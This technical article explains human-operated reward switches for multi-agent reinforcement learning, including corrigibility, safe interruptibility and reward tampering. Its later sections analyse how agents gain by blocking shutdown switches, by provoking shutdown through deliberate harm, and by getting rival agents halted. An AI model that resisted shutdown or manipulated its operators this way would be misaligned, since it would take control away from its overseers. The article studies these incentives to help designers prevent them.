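# Human-operated switches that change the reward functions of multi-agent reinforcement learning systems

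## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the problem of human override

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, act in a shared environment and learn to choose actions that earn them more numerical reward. A person supervising the agents will sometimes need to stop them or give them other work. One way to do that is to add switches, which are binary signals that a human sets and every agent can see. The switches determine each agent's reward function, the rule that turns events into a score. For instance, delivery robots in a warehouse might earn reward for each parcel they deliver when a switch is off and for clearing the aisles when it is on.

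Research on human-operated reward switches for multi-agent systems is fragmented. Most of it concerns a single agent with a single button. Because of how agents in multi-agent systems learn, the results do not automatically apply to them.

### How one agent learns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) calls the simplest setting a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees the full state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. The reward function specifies the task, and the agent has no other information about what its designers wanted.

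Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to weigh earlier rewards against later ones. It usually multiplies a reward n steps in the future by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts as 7.29. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) also interprets γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move.

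The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from that state if it acts well. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a and acts well from then on. The two fit together:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. An agent with the correct Q-values can act optimally just by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

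Normally the agent does not know T. Q-learning, an algorithm that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, gets around this by keeping a table of estimates and correcting one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

The learning rate α controls how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose a warehouse robot's estimated Q-value for entering an aisle is 8. It enters, earns a reward of 1, and reaches a state where its best action has an estimated Q-value of 10. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 8.2.

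Because of the "max" in the formula, the update uses the estimated value of the best next action on the robot's list, whatever the robot actually does next. This matters when a human overrules the robot's next action.

For a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed, the estimates converge to the true Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks slowly enough. So the agent has to explore, often by acting at random some of the time.

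### Several learners at once

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game. By his own later account, in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman's paper introduced it to artificial intelligence from game theory. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a tuple

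$$(S, A, T, r, m)$$

where m is the number of agents and S is the set of states. A = A₁ × … × Aₘ is the set of joint actions, each of which lists one action per agent. The transition function T gives the next state for each state and joint action; Littman's more general version gives a probability for each possible next state. Finally, r = (r₁, …, rₘ) holds one reward function per agent, and each rᵢ depends on the state and on the whole joint action. If all the rᵢ are equal, the agents form a team. If there are two agents and one's gain is the other's loss, the game is zero-sum.

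El Mhamdi and colleagues assume that every agent sees the full state. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead gives each agent only a local observation. This difference matters in practice for reward switches, because a switch can guide only agents that can see it.

The small formal change from one agent to several removes the assumption on which the single-agent guarantees rest. Claus and Boutilier (1998) illustrate this in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* with a game in which two agents repeatedly choose between two actions. Both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. While the second agent explores at random, either action earns the first agent 5 on average. Once the second agent settles on one action, the matching action is worth 10 to the first agent and the other is worth 0.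 The correct Q-values have changed because the second agent learned, even though the rules of the game are the same.

Researchers call this non-stationarity. It arises because the other agents are learning. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) points out that if the other agents follow fixed policies, even random ones, single-agent methods suffice.

An agent may also have no policy that is best against every opponent. Littman trained agents to play simplified two-player soccer on a four-by-five grid, then froze each policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The two policies from ordinary Q-learning never scored against these opponents. Two policies from a variant that plans for the worst-case opponent still won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games. Ordinary Q-learning finds policies that always take the same action in the same state, and in this game a defender can block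 any such attack. The right behaviour under the reward function a switch selects may therefore depend on what the other agents are doing under theirs.

Claus and Boutilier distinguish two main ways to apply Q-learning in this setting. An independent learner keeps Q-values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of the environment. A joint action learner keeps a Q-value for every combination of actions, so it has to observe what the other agents did after each step. In the matching game, an independent learner has two entries in its table and a joint action learner has four. The four entries (10, 0, 0, 10) stay correct whatever the other agent learns, but the joint action learner has to revise its estimate of how often the other agent plays each action.

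Averaged over 100 trials of this game, joint action learners coordinated only somewhat better than independent ones despite their extra information, because they still had to choose by averaging their joint values over their beliefs about the partner. Both kinds of learner can also settle on a poor outcome. In another game, two of the matching pairs of actions pay 10 and a safe pair pays 2, but certain mismatches carry a penalty. When the penalty is 100, early random exploration makes the actions that could pay 10 seem very bad, and the agents almost always end up with the safe pair. Neither agent can then do better by changing only its own action, even though the team earns a fifth of what it could.

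Joint action learning also scales badly. N agents with m actions each have m^N joint actions (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Ten robots with five actions each have nearly ten million joint actions in every state, while an independent learner considers only its own five. Independent learning therefore remains common despite its weak foundations. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it may fail to converge except in special settings, though it often performs acceptably in practice.

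For human override, the important difference between joint action learners and independent learners is whether they can attribute a change in reward to another agent's action. If a supervisor stops one robot, a joint action learner nearby can observe that the robot stood still. An independent learner observes only that its own usual action produced a different reward, and it adjusts its Q-values as though the environment had changed.

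### Why stopping a learner is hard

Human override is difficult because an agent that learns from reward may learn to avoid being stopped. Installing a kill switch is easy, and El Mhamdi and colleagues call it "no technical challenge."

An agent can learn to avoid interruptions without understanding them. For example, the robot at the mouth of the aisle might estimate that entering is worth 10 and a detour is worth 8. A supervisor starts to switch the robot off whenever it enters, and the learning algorithm records each stop as the end of the run, with a reward of zero and no future reward. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the estimate for entering falls to 9 after the first stop, 8.1 after the second and 7.29 after the third. The detour now has the higher estimate, so the robot takes it except when it explores. This is a good result if the supervisor wanted the robot to stay out of that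 aisle. But if she stopped it there only because she happened to be standing there, the robot has learned to avoid the person who can stop it.

In a multi-agent system, a human who overrides one agent can change what another agent learns. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, each rewarded for speed and slightly penalized for driving too close to the car in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over to brake, while Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam's braking slows both cars, but he does not brake when Bob's car is close because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns from this that it earns the most reward by tailgating and accepting the small penalty. Adam's brake still works, but he is afraid to use it, so he cannot safely slow down when it snows. The case is a thought experiment, but each step in it follows from ordinary reward maximization.

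More capable agents might not need trial and error to learn to avoid human override. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with a hypothetical robot that knows people could turn it off and can interfere with its off-switch. MuZero presumably has no idea that anyone could stop it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. For the robot, the outcome also depends on its goal, and many goals are easier to achieve while running. Like most work on the subject, the paper's analysis is about one agent.

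### Ways to override, and what "corrigible" means

An operator can override a learning agent by replacing its actions, by cutting its power, or by changing what earns it reward.

An interruption temporarily replaces an agent's actions, as when Adam brakes, but leaves its reward function unchanged. The hope is that the interruption doesn't affect the agent's learning, a property that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong named safe interruptibility in 2016. Cutting the power is cruder and not always safe. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an agent in the middle of a construction project that could endanger people nearby if it dropped control of its heavy machinery as soon as it received the shutdown signal.

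Changing the reward function can do more than stop the agents, because a reward function can describe any task that the designers know how to score. The same mechanism can have the agents use their own skills to halt safely, clear an aisle or return to their deliveries.

The price is that the agents must cooperate with the change. An agent that is good at earning reward for parcels will, by that standard, usually do worse once parcels stop counting. Soares and colleagues call an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, in spite of incentives of this kind. They spell out four minimum requirements:

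- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the term "corrigible reasoning" in a Facebook comment in May 2014. It named an idea that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already been discussing. The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" brought the term into the technical literature, and three of its four authors worked at the institute. Writers have since used the term in several broader and narrower senses. Thornley prefers "shutdownable" for an agent that shuts down when people want it to, a term that doesn't cover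 repairs, modifications or successor agents.

All of this describes one agent and its programmers. The natural extension to a group is that no agent should undermine the correction of any other. This needs to be stated because Bob's car could have obeyed every command Bob gave it and still have taken the brake away from Adam.

A reward switch gives its operator real control if each agent meets three conditions. First, the agent must behave correctly under every setting, including settings it rarely met in training and those that give its neighbours different work. Second, it must neither prevent nor provoke a flip of the switch. Third, it must keep the switch working, so that the signal still reaches every agent after a wire fails or an agent builds a replacement for itself. Meeting one condition doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an agent with no interest in whether anyone flips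 the switch may also have no interest in repairing it.

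## How a switch selects the reward function

Checking those three conditions requires an exact definition of the switch. The definition adds to the Markov game a record of the switches' positions and a rule for how those positions change.

Suppose there are k switches, each either off (0) or on (1). The switch setting w lists all their positions at one moment, so w is an element of {0,1}ᵏ. With two switches, for example, w = (1, 0) means that the first is on and the second is off. Each agent i then has a reward function

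$$R_i(s, a, w)$$

that depends on the state s, the joint action a and the setting w. For any fixed w this is an ordinary reward function, and it is the active one for as long as the switches stay put. The simplest convention is that the setting at the start of a step decides the reward for that step.

The rule for change is a probability, F(w′ | s, a, w), that the next setting will be w′. The human operator is part of F. If she flips switches purely at random, F depends only on w. If she reacts to what she sees, F also depends on s and a, and the agents can influence her. The Q-value becomes

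$$Q_i(s,w,a) = R_i(s,a,w) + \gamma \sum_{s',w'} T(s,a,s')\,F(w' \mid s,a,w)\,V_i(s',w')$$

where V_i(s′, w′) still depends on how the other agents behave.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same model for a single agent. It has a parameter θ in place of w, and one transition function updates both the state and θ. θ represents a person's changing preferences, beliefs and emotions, so it drifts and responds to influence, whereas an operator sets a switch on purpose.

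In the formula, the switch position w is an ordinary feature of the environment, like whether a door is open. An agent that would open a door to earn more reward has the same kind of reason to move the switch. The designer wants only the operator to move it, but the formula doesn't include that restriction.

An agent also has to see w to follow it. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step for working when its switch is off and 0.2 per step for standing still when it is on, and the switch is on half the time. A robot that can't see the switch earns an average of 0.5 per step by always working and 0.1 by always standing still, so it will learn to work whether the switch is on or off.

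### A carrier and a packer

The numbers in this example are invented. A carrier robot brings parcels to a packer robot, and a single switch selects the carrier's reward function. While the switch is off, the carrier earns 1 a step for working. Once it is on, the carrier earns 0.2 a step for standing still and nothing for working. The packer earns 1 a step while the carrier works and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9, and the switch stays on once flipped.

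A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If each robot does what its active reward function pays for, the values are:

| | Switch off, and stays off | Switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | 10 | 2 |
| Packer | 10 | 0 |

The switch doesn't change the packer's reward function, which is the same in both columns. The packer loses all its reward only because the carrier stops. This can't happen in a single-agent system, because there is no other agent whose behaviour the switch could change.

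Flipping the switch can also change the kind of game the agents are playing. While the switch is off, the carrier and the packer are a team, since both earn 1 exactly when the carrier works. When the operator turns it on to stop the carrier, the carrier earns by standing still and the packer earns only if the carrier works, so their interests are opposed. In the terms of *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019), the cooperative game has become a mixed one, in which the agents' reward functions can be related in any way.

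Once the switch is on for good, the carrier will stand still whether the reward for doing so is 0.2 or 20 per step, because working earns no reward. Multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best under it, but it does change how one setting compares with another, and so how much the carrier would gain or lose from a flip. Designers who tune each reward function separately can easily overlook this.

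### Choices for the designer

A designer first has to decide how many switches to use. One switch for all agents is simple and changes every agent's task at the same moment, but the operator can't stop the carrier without also giving the packer a new reward function. A separate switch for each agent gives finer control, but each added switch doubles the number of settings, so three switches give 8 settings and 10 give 1,024.

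The number of switch combinations multiplies the number of joint actions. If each of ten robots has five actions and its own two-position switch, a joint action learner needs 5¹⁰ × 2¹⁰ = ten billion Q-values for every state of the warehouse, while an independent learner needs 5 × 2¹⁰ = 5,120.

If each robot's reward depends only on its own switch, the designer has to write only two reward functions per robot, or 20 for the whole group, instead of 1,024 per robot. This saves work only in writing the reward functions. The packer's best action may still depend on whether the carrier's switch is on, so the packer has to learn how to behave in settings that don't change its own reward function.

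The designer then chooses whether the switch halts an agent or redirects it. She can halt the agent by rewarding it for standing still, or for shutting down in an orderly way if stopping abruptly would be dangerous. She can redirect it by rewarding it for a different task. Redirection makes use of an agent that would otherwise be idle, but each alternative task needs its own reward function, which can have its own errors. The agent must also have practised the alternative task before the operator needs it done.

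Whether the operator can undo a flip affects the values in both settings. Suppose that once the carrier has halted, there is a 10% chance at each step that the operator will restart it for good. Its value while halted, V, then satisfies

$$V = 0.2 + 0.9\,(0.9\,V + 0.1 \times 10)$$

which gives about 5.8 instead of 2. The packer's value rises from 0 to about 4.7 by the same reasoning. So a reversible switch costs both robots roughly half as much as a permanent one. It also lets the operator correct her own mistakes, which is probably the better reason to want it. The drawback is that the agents then have something at stake in the flip back as well as in the first flip.

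Switches can also conflict. Suppose one switch rewards a robot for halting and another rewards it for clearing an aisle, and someone turns on both. The designer has to notice this conflict under the model, because R_i needs a value at w = (1, 1). Adding the two rewards is dangerous. If the robot gets 0.2 for standing still and 1 for clearing the aisle, it will clear the aisle with its halt switch on. A rule that halting always takes priority is safer. Conflicts between agents are harder to spot, because each reward function can look sensible by itself. For example, one robot's switch might reward it for emptying an aisle while another's rewards it for stacking parcels there. Finding such a conflict requires examining the switch settings in combination.

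The last choice is which agents observe which switches. An agent needs to observe the switches that determine its own reward. It may also need to observe switches that change its neighbours' behaviour, since otherwise a flip looks like an unexplained change in the environment, and it may need to know that its neighbours have observed the switch.

Suppose two robots are carrying a shelf together and an operator uses a switch to direct them to turn towards a new dock. If both turn, each gets a reward of 10. If only one turns, they drop the shelf and each gets −10. If both go on to the old dock, each gets 0. The first robot sees the switch but estimates only a one in four chance that the second saw it too and will turn. Its expected reward is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5 for turning and 0.25 × (−10) = −2.5 for going on, so it goes on. If the second robot makes the same calculation, neither turns,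 even though both saw the switch and have the right reward function.

Telling each robot that the others saw the switch would help, but a robot might still be unsure whether the others know this. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Unlike private radio messages, a light above the warehouse floor comes close to making the switch's setting common knowledge, provided each robot can see the light and see that the others are facing it.

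*Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Neary, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a related check for a team that tracks its progress through events such as the press of a button. Each agent has a list of the events it can register. When an agent registers an event that is also on other agents' lists, it checks whether those agents have registered it too. They move on to the next stage of the task only if all of them have. The paper also gives a formal test of whether the lists are long enough for the agents' partial views of the task to add up to the whole. If the test fails, the designer gives some agents access to more events and runs it again. A similar test would help designers decide which agents need to see which switch.

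### Two meanings of "maximize reward"

Once the setting can change, an instruction to maximize reward is ambiguous. The agent could add up whatever reward is active at each future step:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n R_i(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n}, w_{t+n})$$

Or it could judge the whole future by the reward function that is active now:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{n \ge 0} \gamma^n R_i(s_{t+n}, a_{t+n}, w_t)$$

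The two formulas differ only in the last subscript. Carroll and colleagues call the first objective "real-time reward". *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) discusses the second as "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function, and studies it as a way to remove an agent's reason to tamper with its own reward function.

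The two objectives can assign very different values to the carrier's future. Suppose the carrier has one more step of work before a flip that is certain to happen. Under the real-time objective, its future is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which includes the reward it will earn for standing still after the flip. Under the current-setting objective, the future is worth only 1 if the carrier foresees that it will halt, because its present reward function gives no reward for standing still. If it instead plans as though it will keep working, the future is worth 10, the same as if no flip were coming. The current-setting objective therefore does not specify whether the agent takes into account that it will later pursue a different reward. What the carrier would gain by interfering with the switch depends on which of these three values it uses.

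The packer's reward function is the same in both settings, so if the packer foresees the halt, its future is worth 1 under both objectives. Judging the future by today's reward function can therefore change how an agent values a flip of its own switch without changing how it values a flip of its neighbour's.

A single-agent example from Carroll and colleagues shows how the choice of reward function changes what a system does. A recommender system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first, so the first one gives the system a reward of −100. Seeing it makes him like them, and each later one gives a reward of 100. For any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximizes real-time reward always shows him conspiracy theories. A system that evaluates everything by Bob's initial preferences never does. However, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the second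 system always shows them to him, and he remains one.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for settings where preferences can change, and finds that each either encourages undesirable influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. Adding the reward parameter θ to the state makes the decision problem well defined but doesn't determine which preferences should count.

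A switch removes part of this difficulty. It isn't clear whether the earlier or the later Bob should have authority over the recommender, but the operator of a switch is supposed to have authority over the robots, and the current setting expresses her latest decision. The agent therefore shouldn't judge everything by the initial setting, because a carrier built that way would keep working after the flip. It has to read the switch again at every step. This still doesn't settle how the agent should regard settings that the operator hasn't chosen yet.

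Carroll and colleagues call a problem "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best under every reward function that could become active. They treat this ambiguity as a source of trouble, but a switch needs it to redirect agents. If one policy were best under both settings, flipping the switch would give the agents no reason to change their behavior.

Ordinary Q-learning pursues the real-time objective if the agent sees the setting. After each step its target is

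$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', w', a')$$

and the w′ means that the agent reads its estimate for the new setting. Replacing w′ with w gives a learner that estimates, for each setting, what the future would be worth if the switches never moved again. That learner ignores a coming flip completely, including the flip's effect on other agents. The more usual proposal, as *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes it, is an agent with a model of its environment. The agent simulates what would follow from different policies and scores the results with its current or initial reward function. This is easiest when the agent knows what its reward function is, and a visible switch tells it.

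### Related designs

No paper appears to propose the complete design, in which a human sets switches that several learning agents can see and each setting gives every agent a reward function. Two recent papers come close, but neither includes switches that select reward functions. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) studies correction in games where an agent is uncertain about human preferences. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), one AI system chooses when to defer to one human. Other research includes parts of the design, but either something other than a human operates the switch or the switch changes something other than the task.

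The reward machine is the closest in form to such a switch. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it for a single agent. A reward machine has a finite set of internal states, each of which outputs a reward function, and events in the environment move the machine from one state to another. A machine for a robot that delivers coffee might have two working states. In the first, the robot earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves the machine to the second, where the robot earns a reward for reaching the office.

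The robot must choose its actions based on both s and the machine's state u, just as a robot with a switch must use both s and w. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that this problem is an ordinary Markov decision process on pairs (s, u), so the usual single-agent learning methods apply. A human switch would fit into this framework if "the switch is on" were one of the events.

The robot changes the machine's state by doing its job, as its designers intend. Fetching the coffee moves the machine to a state in which the robot can earn reward. With a human-operated switch, a person changes the state. The mathematics is much the same, but the designers don't want the agent to influence the transitions.

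Reward machines may also offer a way to handle the large number of settings. The agent knows the reward function for every machine state, so after each step, the learning algorithm can also compute what that step would have earned in the other machine states and update their Q-values. With ten switches, one step could in principle improve the estimates for all 1,024 settings.

With several agents, experience from one switch setting can only partly be reused for another. Suppose the carrier moves while every switch is off. It can calculate what the same move would have earned with the packer's switch on, but the packer would probably have acted differently. A joint action learner can still use the experience, because each of its Q-values is for a particular combination of actions, but an independent learner would mix rewards from one setting with its neighbours' behaviour from another.

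Neary and colleagues get around such problems by training each agent alone on its own part of the team's reward machine. In one task, three agents have to press coloured buttons to open paths for one another so that the first can reach a goal. When an agent needs a teammate to do something, the training program simulates the teammate's signal with probability 0.3 at each opportunity. In another task, where ten agents had to meet before going to separate goals, agents trained this way quickly learned a successful team policy, while the two rival methods tested did not succeed within the allowed training time. A central controller for just three agents would have to store about two billion values.

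These results don't carry over directly to a human switch. To split the task in this way, Neary and colleagues require every event to be under the control of at least one agent, meaning it can't happen unless that agent is in certain places. But an operator can flip a switch wherever the robots are. Other multi-agent methods have something close to a redirect switch, operated by a learned policy instead of a person. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* (2024) describes hierarchical systems in which a "meta policy" learns which subtask to give each agent.

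In two systems by David Mguni, Taher Jafferjee and their co-authors, a learning agent rather than a human operates a binary switch on the reward. In LIGS (2021), an extra agent called the Generator observes a team of cooperating agents and chooses when to add a bonus to their shared reward. The team's reward at each step is R + F·I, where R is the ordinary reward, F is the bonus and I is the switch, either 0 or 1. The Generator incurs a fixed penalty for each activation, so it uses the bonus only where it is likely to help. ROSA, from *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (2023), works in the same way with one agent in place of the team.

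The bonus is meant to speed up learning without changing what the agents should end up doing. If the Generator chooses the number θ at one step, the agents receive θ then and lose θ/γ at the next. With γ = 0.9, for example, a bonus of 0.9 is followed one step later by a deduction of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. The bonuses therefore cancel over time, and the policy that was best without them is still best with them. Mguni and colleagues prove this for both systems. This property is useful in a training aid, but a human-operated reward switch cannot have it, because the switch has to change which policy is best.

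Other work switches control between a person and a machine and leaves the task unchanged. In *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans* (2020), by Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues, a learned policy decides at each step which member of a team of humans and machines will act. It tries to minimize the sum of three penalties, one for poor performance on the task, one for whoever is in control, and one for each change of control, since handovers burden the human. The paper proves that the gap between the policy's total penalty and that of the best possible policy grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average gap per step shrinks towards zero. For simplicity, it assumes that switching doesn't change how the humans and machines act. That may be reasonable for a trained driver and a finished program, but the main difficulty with an agent that is still learning is that switching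 can change how it acts.

*Flip-Team*, by Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), gives the human more authority. Either the human or the machine controls the system at any time, and each can request a change. Control passes from human to machine only if both agree. If the machine is in control and doesn't agree to hand over, the human can still try to override it, and succeeds with probability p. Unlike the players in an earlier model called FlipDyn, who compete for control, the human and the machine cooperate to minimize a single shared cost, so a switch changes only who acts.

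The best policy depends considerably on the probability p. In one simulation of 40 steps, the human never gained by overriding the machine's choice when p was below about 0.64, because attempts took effort and failed too often. At p = 0.9, overriding was best in 32 of the 40 steps. In a second simulation, of keeping a car in its lane, the best switching policy lowered a bound on the worst-case cost by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout. Leaving the human in control throughout lowered it by 17.64%, so most of the reduction came from having a human drive.

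A reward switch can fail in the same way if the signal doesn't get through, and a designer can model this by including a success probability in F. The shared cost is harder to apply to a reward switch. Banik and Hovakimyan acknowledge that even partly misaligned objectives would need different techniques. In the warehouse, the operator wants the carrier to stop, but the carrier loses 8 and the packer loses 10 when the switch is flipped.

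## Why agents may want to block, press or hide a switch

An agent that scores lower after the switch is flipped has something to gain by preventing the flip, and that is all "wanting" to block the switch means here.

Suppose the switch setting is w and a flip would change it to w′ at the next step. Agent i's control incentive is the discounted difference between its values in the two settings:

$$C_i = \gamma\,\big[\,V_i(s', w) - V_i(s', w')\,\big]$$

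Here s′ is the next state, and the discount factor γ appears because the flip takes effect one step from now. The agent gains by preventing the flip if C_i is positive and by causing it if C_i is negative. C_i is zero only when the two values are equal.

The formula also shows how much reward an agent would give up to interfere. If the flip has probability p, the agent's expected future return is γV_i(s′, w) − pC_i. An action that lowers p by 0.2 therefore raises that return by 0.2 × C_i, and an agent that maximizes its objective will take the action whenever doing so means giving up less reward than that.

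### One robot and its own switch

In the warehouse example, the carrier's future rewards are worth 10 while its switch stays off and 2 once it is on. If a flip is due at the next step, the carrier gains 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2 by blocking it permanently. Delaying the flip by one step gains it only 0.9 × (2.8 − 2) = 0.72, which is less than the reward of 1 it earns from a step of work. The carrier would therefore give up seven steps of work to disable the switch permanently, but not even one to delay the flip by a step.

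The incentive depends on the carrier's reward for standing still. If that reward is x per step, the halted carrier's future is worth 10x and its control incentive is 9(1 − x), which is zero only at x = 1. At x = 1.5, the halted carrier's future is worth 15, and the carrier gains 4.5 by getting the operator to halt it.

A small incentive to interfere may have no effect, because interfering usually means giving something up. Suppose the carrier can give up one step's reward to change the chance of a flip by 20 percentage points. It will block the switch if x is below about 0.44, try to trigger it if x is above about 1.56, and leave it alone in between. If giving up one step's reward let it decide for certain whether the flip happens, that middle range would shrink to between 0.89 and 1.11, so a more capable robot needs more carefully balanced rewards.

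Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this for one agent with one shutdown button. For any costly action that makes a press less likely, some shutdown reward is low enough that the agent takes the action, and for any costly action that makes a press more likely, some shutdown reward is high enough. They consider a high shutdown reward potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do deliberate harm to make its programmers press it. For example, a carrier that gets a reward of 1.5 for standing still after a press might start dropping parcels to cause one.

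Setting x = 1 makes working and halting equally valuable to the carrier only while its prospects stay the same. If a damaged wheel reduced its reward from work to 0.6 per step, working would be worth 6 and halting 10. The carrier would then gain 3.6 by getting the operator to halt it. Compensation proposals therefore usually calculate the amount when the switch is flipped.

Thornley reaches similar conclusions for a wider class of agents, including some that do not maximize an expected score. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. His first theorem shows that, under conditions that look innocuous, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. A second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these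 preferences. A third shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button.

Making the carrier more patient, by raising its discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, increases its control incentive from 7.2 to 79.2. Its future is then worth 100 with the switch off and 20 with it on. An impatient carrier would interfere less, but it would also be worse at any job whose reward comes late.

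These figures assume that the carrier counts the reward active at each future step. If it evaluates future steps with its present reward function and predicts that it will halt, it gains 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 by blocking the flip. Raising the reward for standing still has no effect on this carrier, because its present reward function ignores that reward. If it instead plans as though it will keep working, it expects the same return under either setting and gains nothing by blocking the flip.

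Everitt, Hutter and colleagues illustrate these three ways of planning with a grid on which a single agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting a user corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on two tiles, one for rocks and one for diamonds, which work much like switches.

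The best policy differs for each agent:

- An agent that maximizes whatever reward it will receive sets both tiles to pay and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees the effect of a change, avoids both the user and the tiles. It goes on collecting rocks.
- An agent that uses its present reward function but ignores future changes neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. It ends up collecting diamonds, as the designers intended.

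With a switch, it seems right to design the agent to ignore future changes to its reward function, at least when there is only one agent. The paper's claim depends on the reward function being "private", meaning that it cannot directly affect the rest of the environment. A switch that several agents can see will often violate this assumption.

### Other agents' switches

The packer's reward function never changes, but the packer gains 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9 by preventing a flip of the carrier's switch. This is more than the 7.2 the carrier would gain.

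Fixing the carrier's incentive does not change the packer's. If the carrier received a reward of 1 per step for standing still, it would be indifferent to the flip, but the packer would still gain 9 by preventing it. An operator who tested only the carrier would miss the packer's incentive. If the reward for standing still were 1.5 per step, the robots would compete over the switch, because the carrier would gain 4.5 from a flip and the packer would lose 9.

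One agent's obedience to the switch can even give another agent a reason to guard it. The packer would have no such reason if the carrier didn't obey the switch.

When agents depend on each other, each may gain by stopping the operator from using the other's switch as well as its own. A larger group therefore gives the operator more potential opponents. Suppose ten packers depend on one carrier. Each packer does better if another one blocks the carrier's switch, because the packer that blocks it gives up some reward while all ten benefit. But the operator loses control if even one packer blocks the switch.

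Rivals have the opposite incentive. Suppose two carriers compete for the same parcels, and each earns 0.5 per step while both work and 1 per step if the other stops. Each carrier's future reward is worth 5 with the rival running and 10 with the rival halted, so each gains 4.5 by getting the other halted at the next step. If a carrier can't reach its rival's switch, it might push crates into the rival's path until the rival appears to be malfunctioning. The operator then halts a healthy robot. Her switch works as designed, but the other carrier's behavior has in effect determined how she uses it.

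A visible switch can also restore the carrier's incentive to block it, which the carrier's planning method was supposed to remove. Suppose the carrier earns reward only for parcels that the packer accepts, and the packer leaves for other work when it sees the carrier's switch turn on. A carrier that plans as though its own task will never change still expects its reward to stop once the packer leaves, so it again gains 9 by blocking the flip. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention a related case, in which an agent changes its reward function to convince others that it is inclined to cooperate.

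An agent could learn to guard another's switch without reasoning about any of this. If the packer happens to park in front of the control panel, and the carrier halts less often when it does, ordinary Q-learning will raise the packer's estimate of the value of parking there.

### Finding incentives with a diagram

Designers rarely know the values needed to calculate C_i, but *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) shows that a diagram of what affects what is enough to rule out some incentives. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for an agent's decisions, diamonds for what it is trying to maximize and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and all other arrows show causal influence. No chain of arrows may lead back to where it began.

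For the packer, one chain in the diagram runs

$$\text{packer's action} \rightarrow \text{carrier's switch} \rightarrow \text{carrier's behaviour} \rightarrow \text{packer's reward}$$

The paper says an agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable if choosing how its decision affected that variable, separately from the decision's other effects, would affect its reward. Such an incentive is possible in a diagram exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's reward. The packer's chain passes through the carrier's switch, so the packer can have this incentive on the switch. The proof covers a single decision by one agent, though choosing a policy for a whole Markov decision process can count as one decision.

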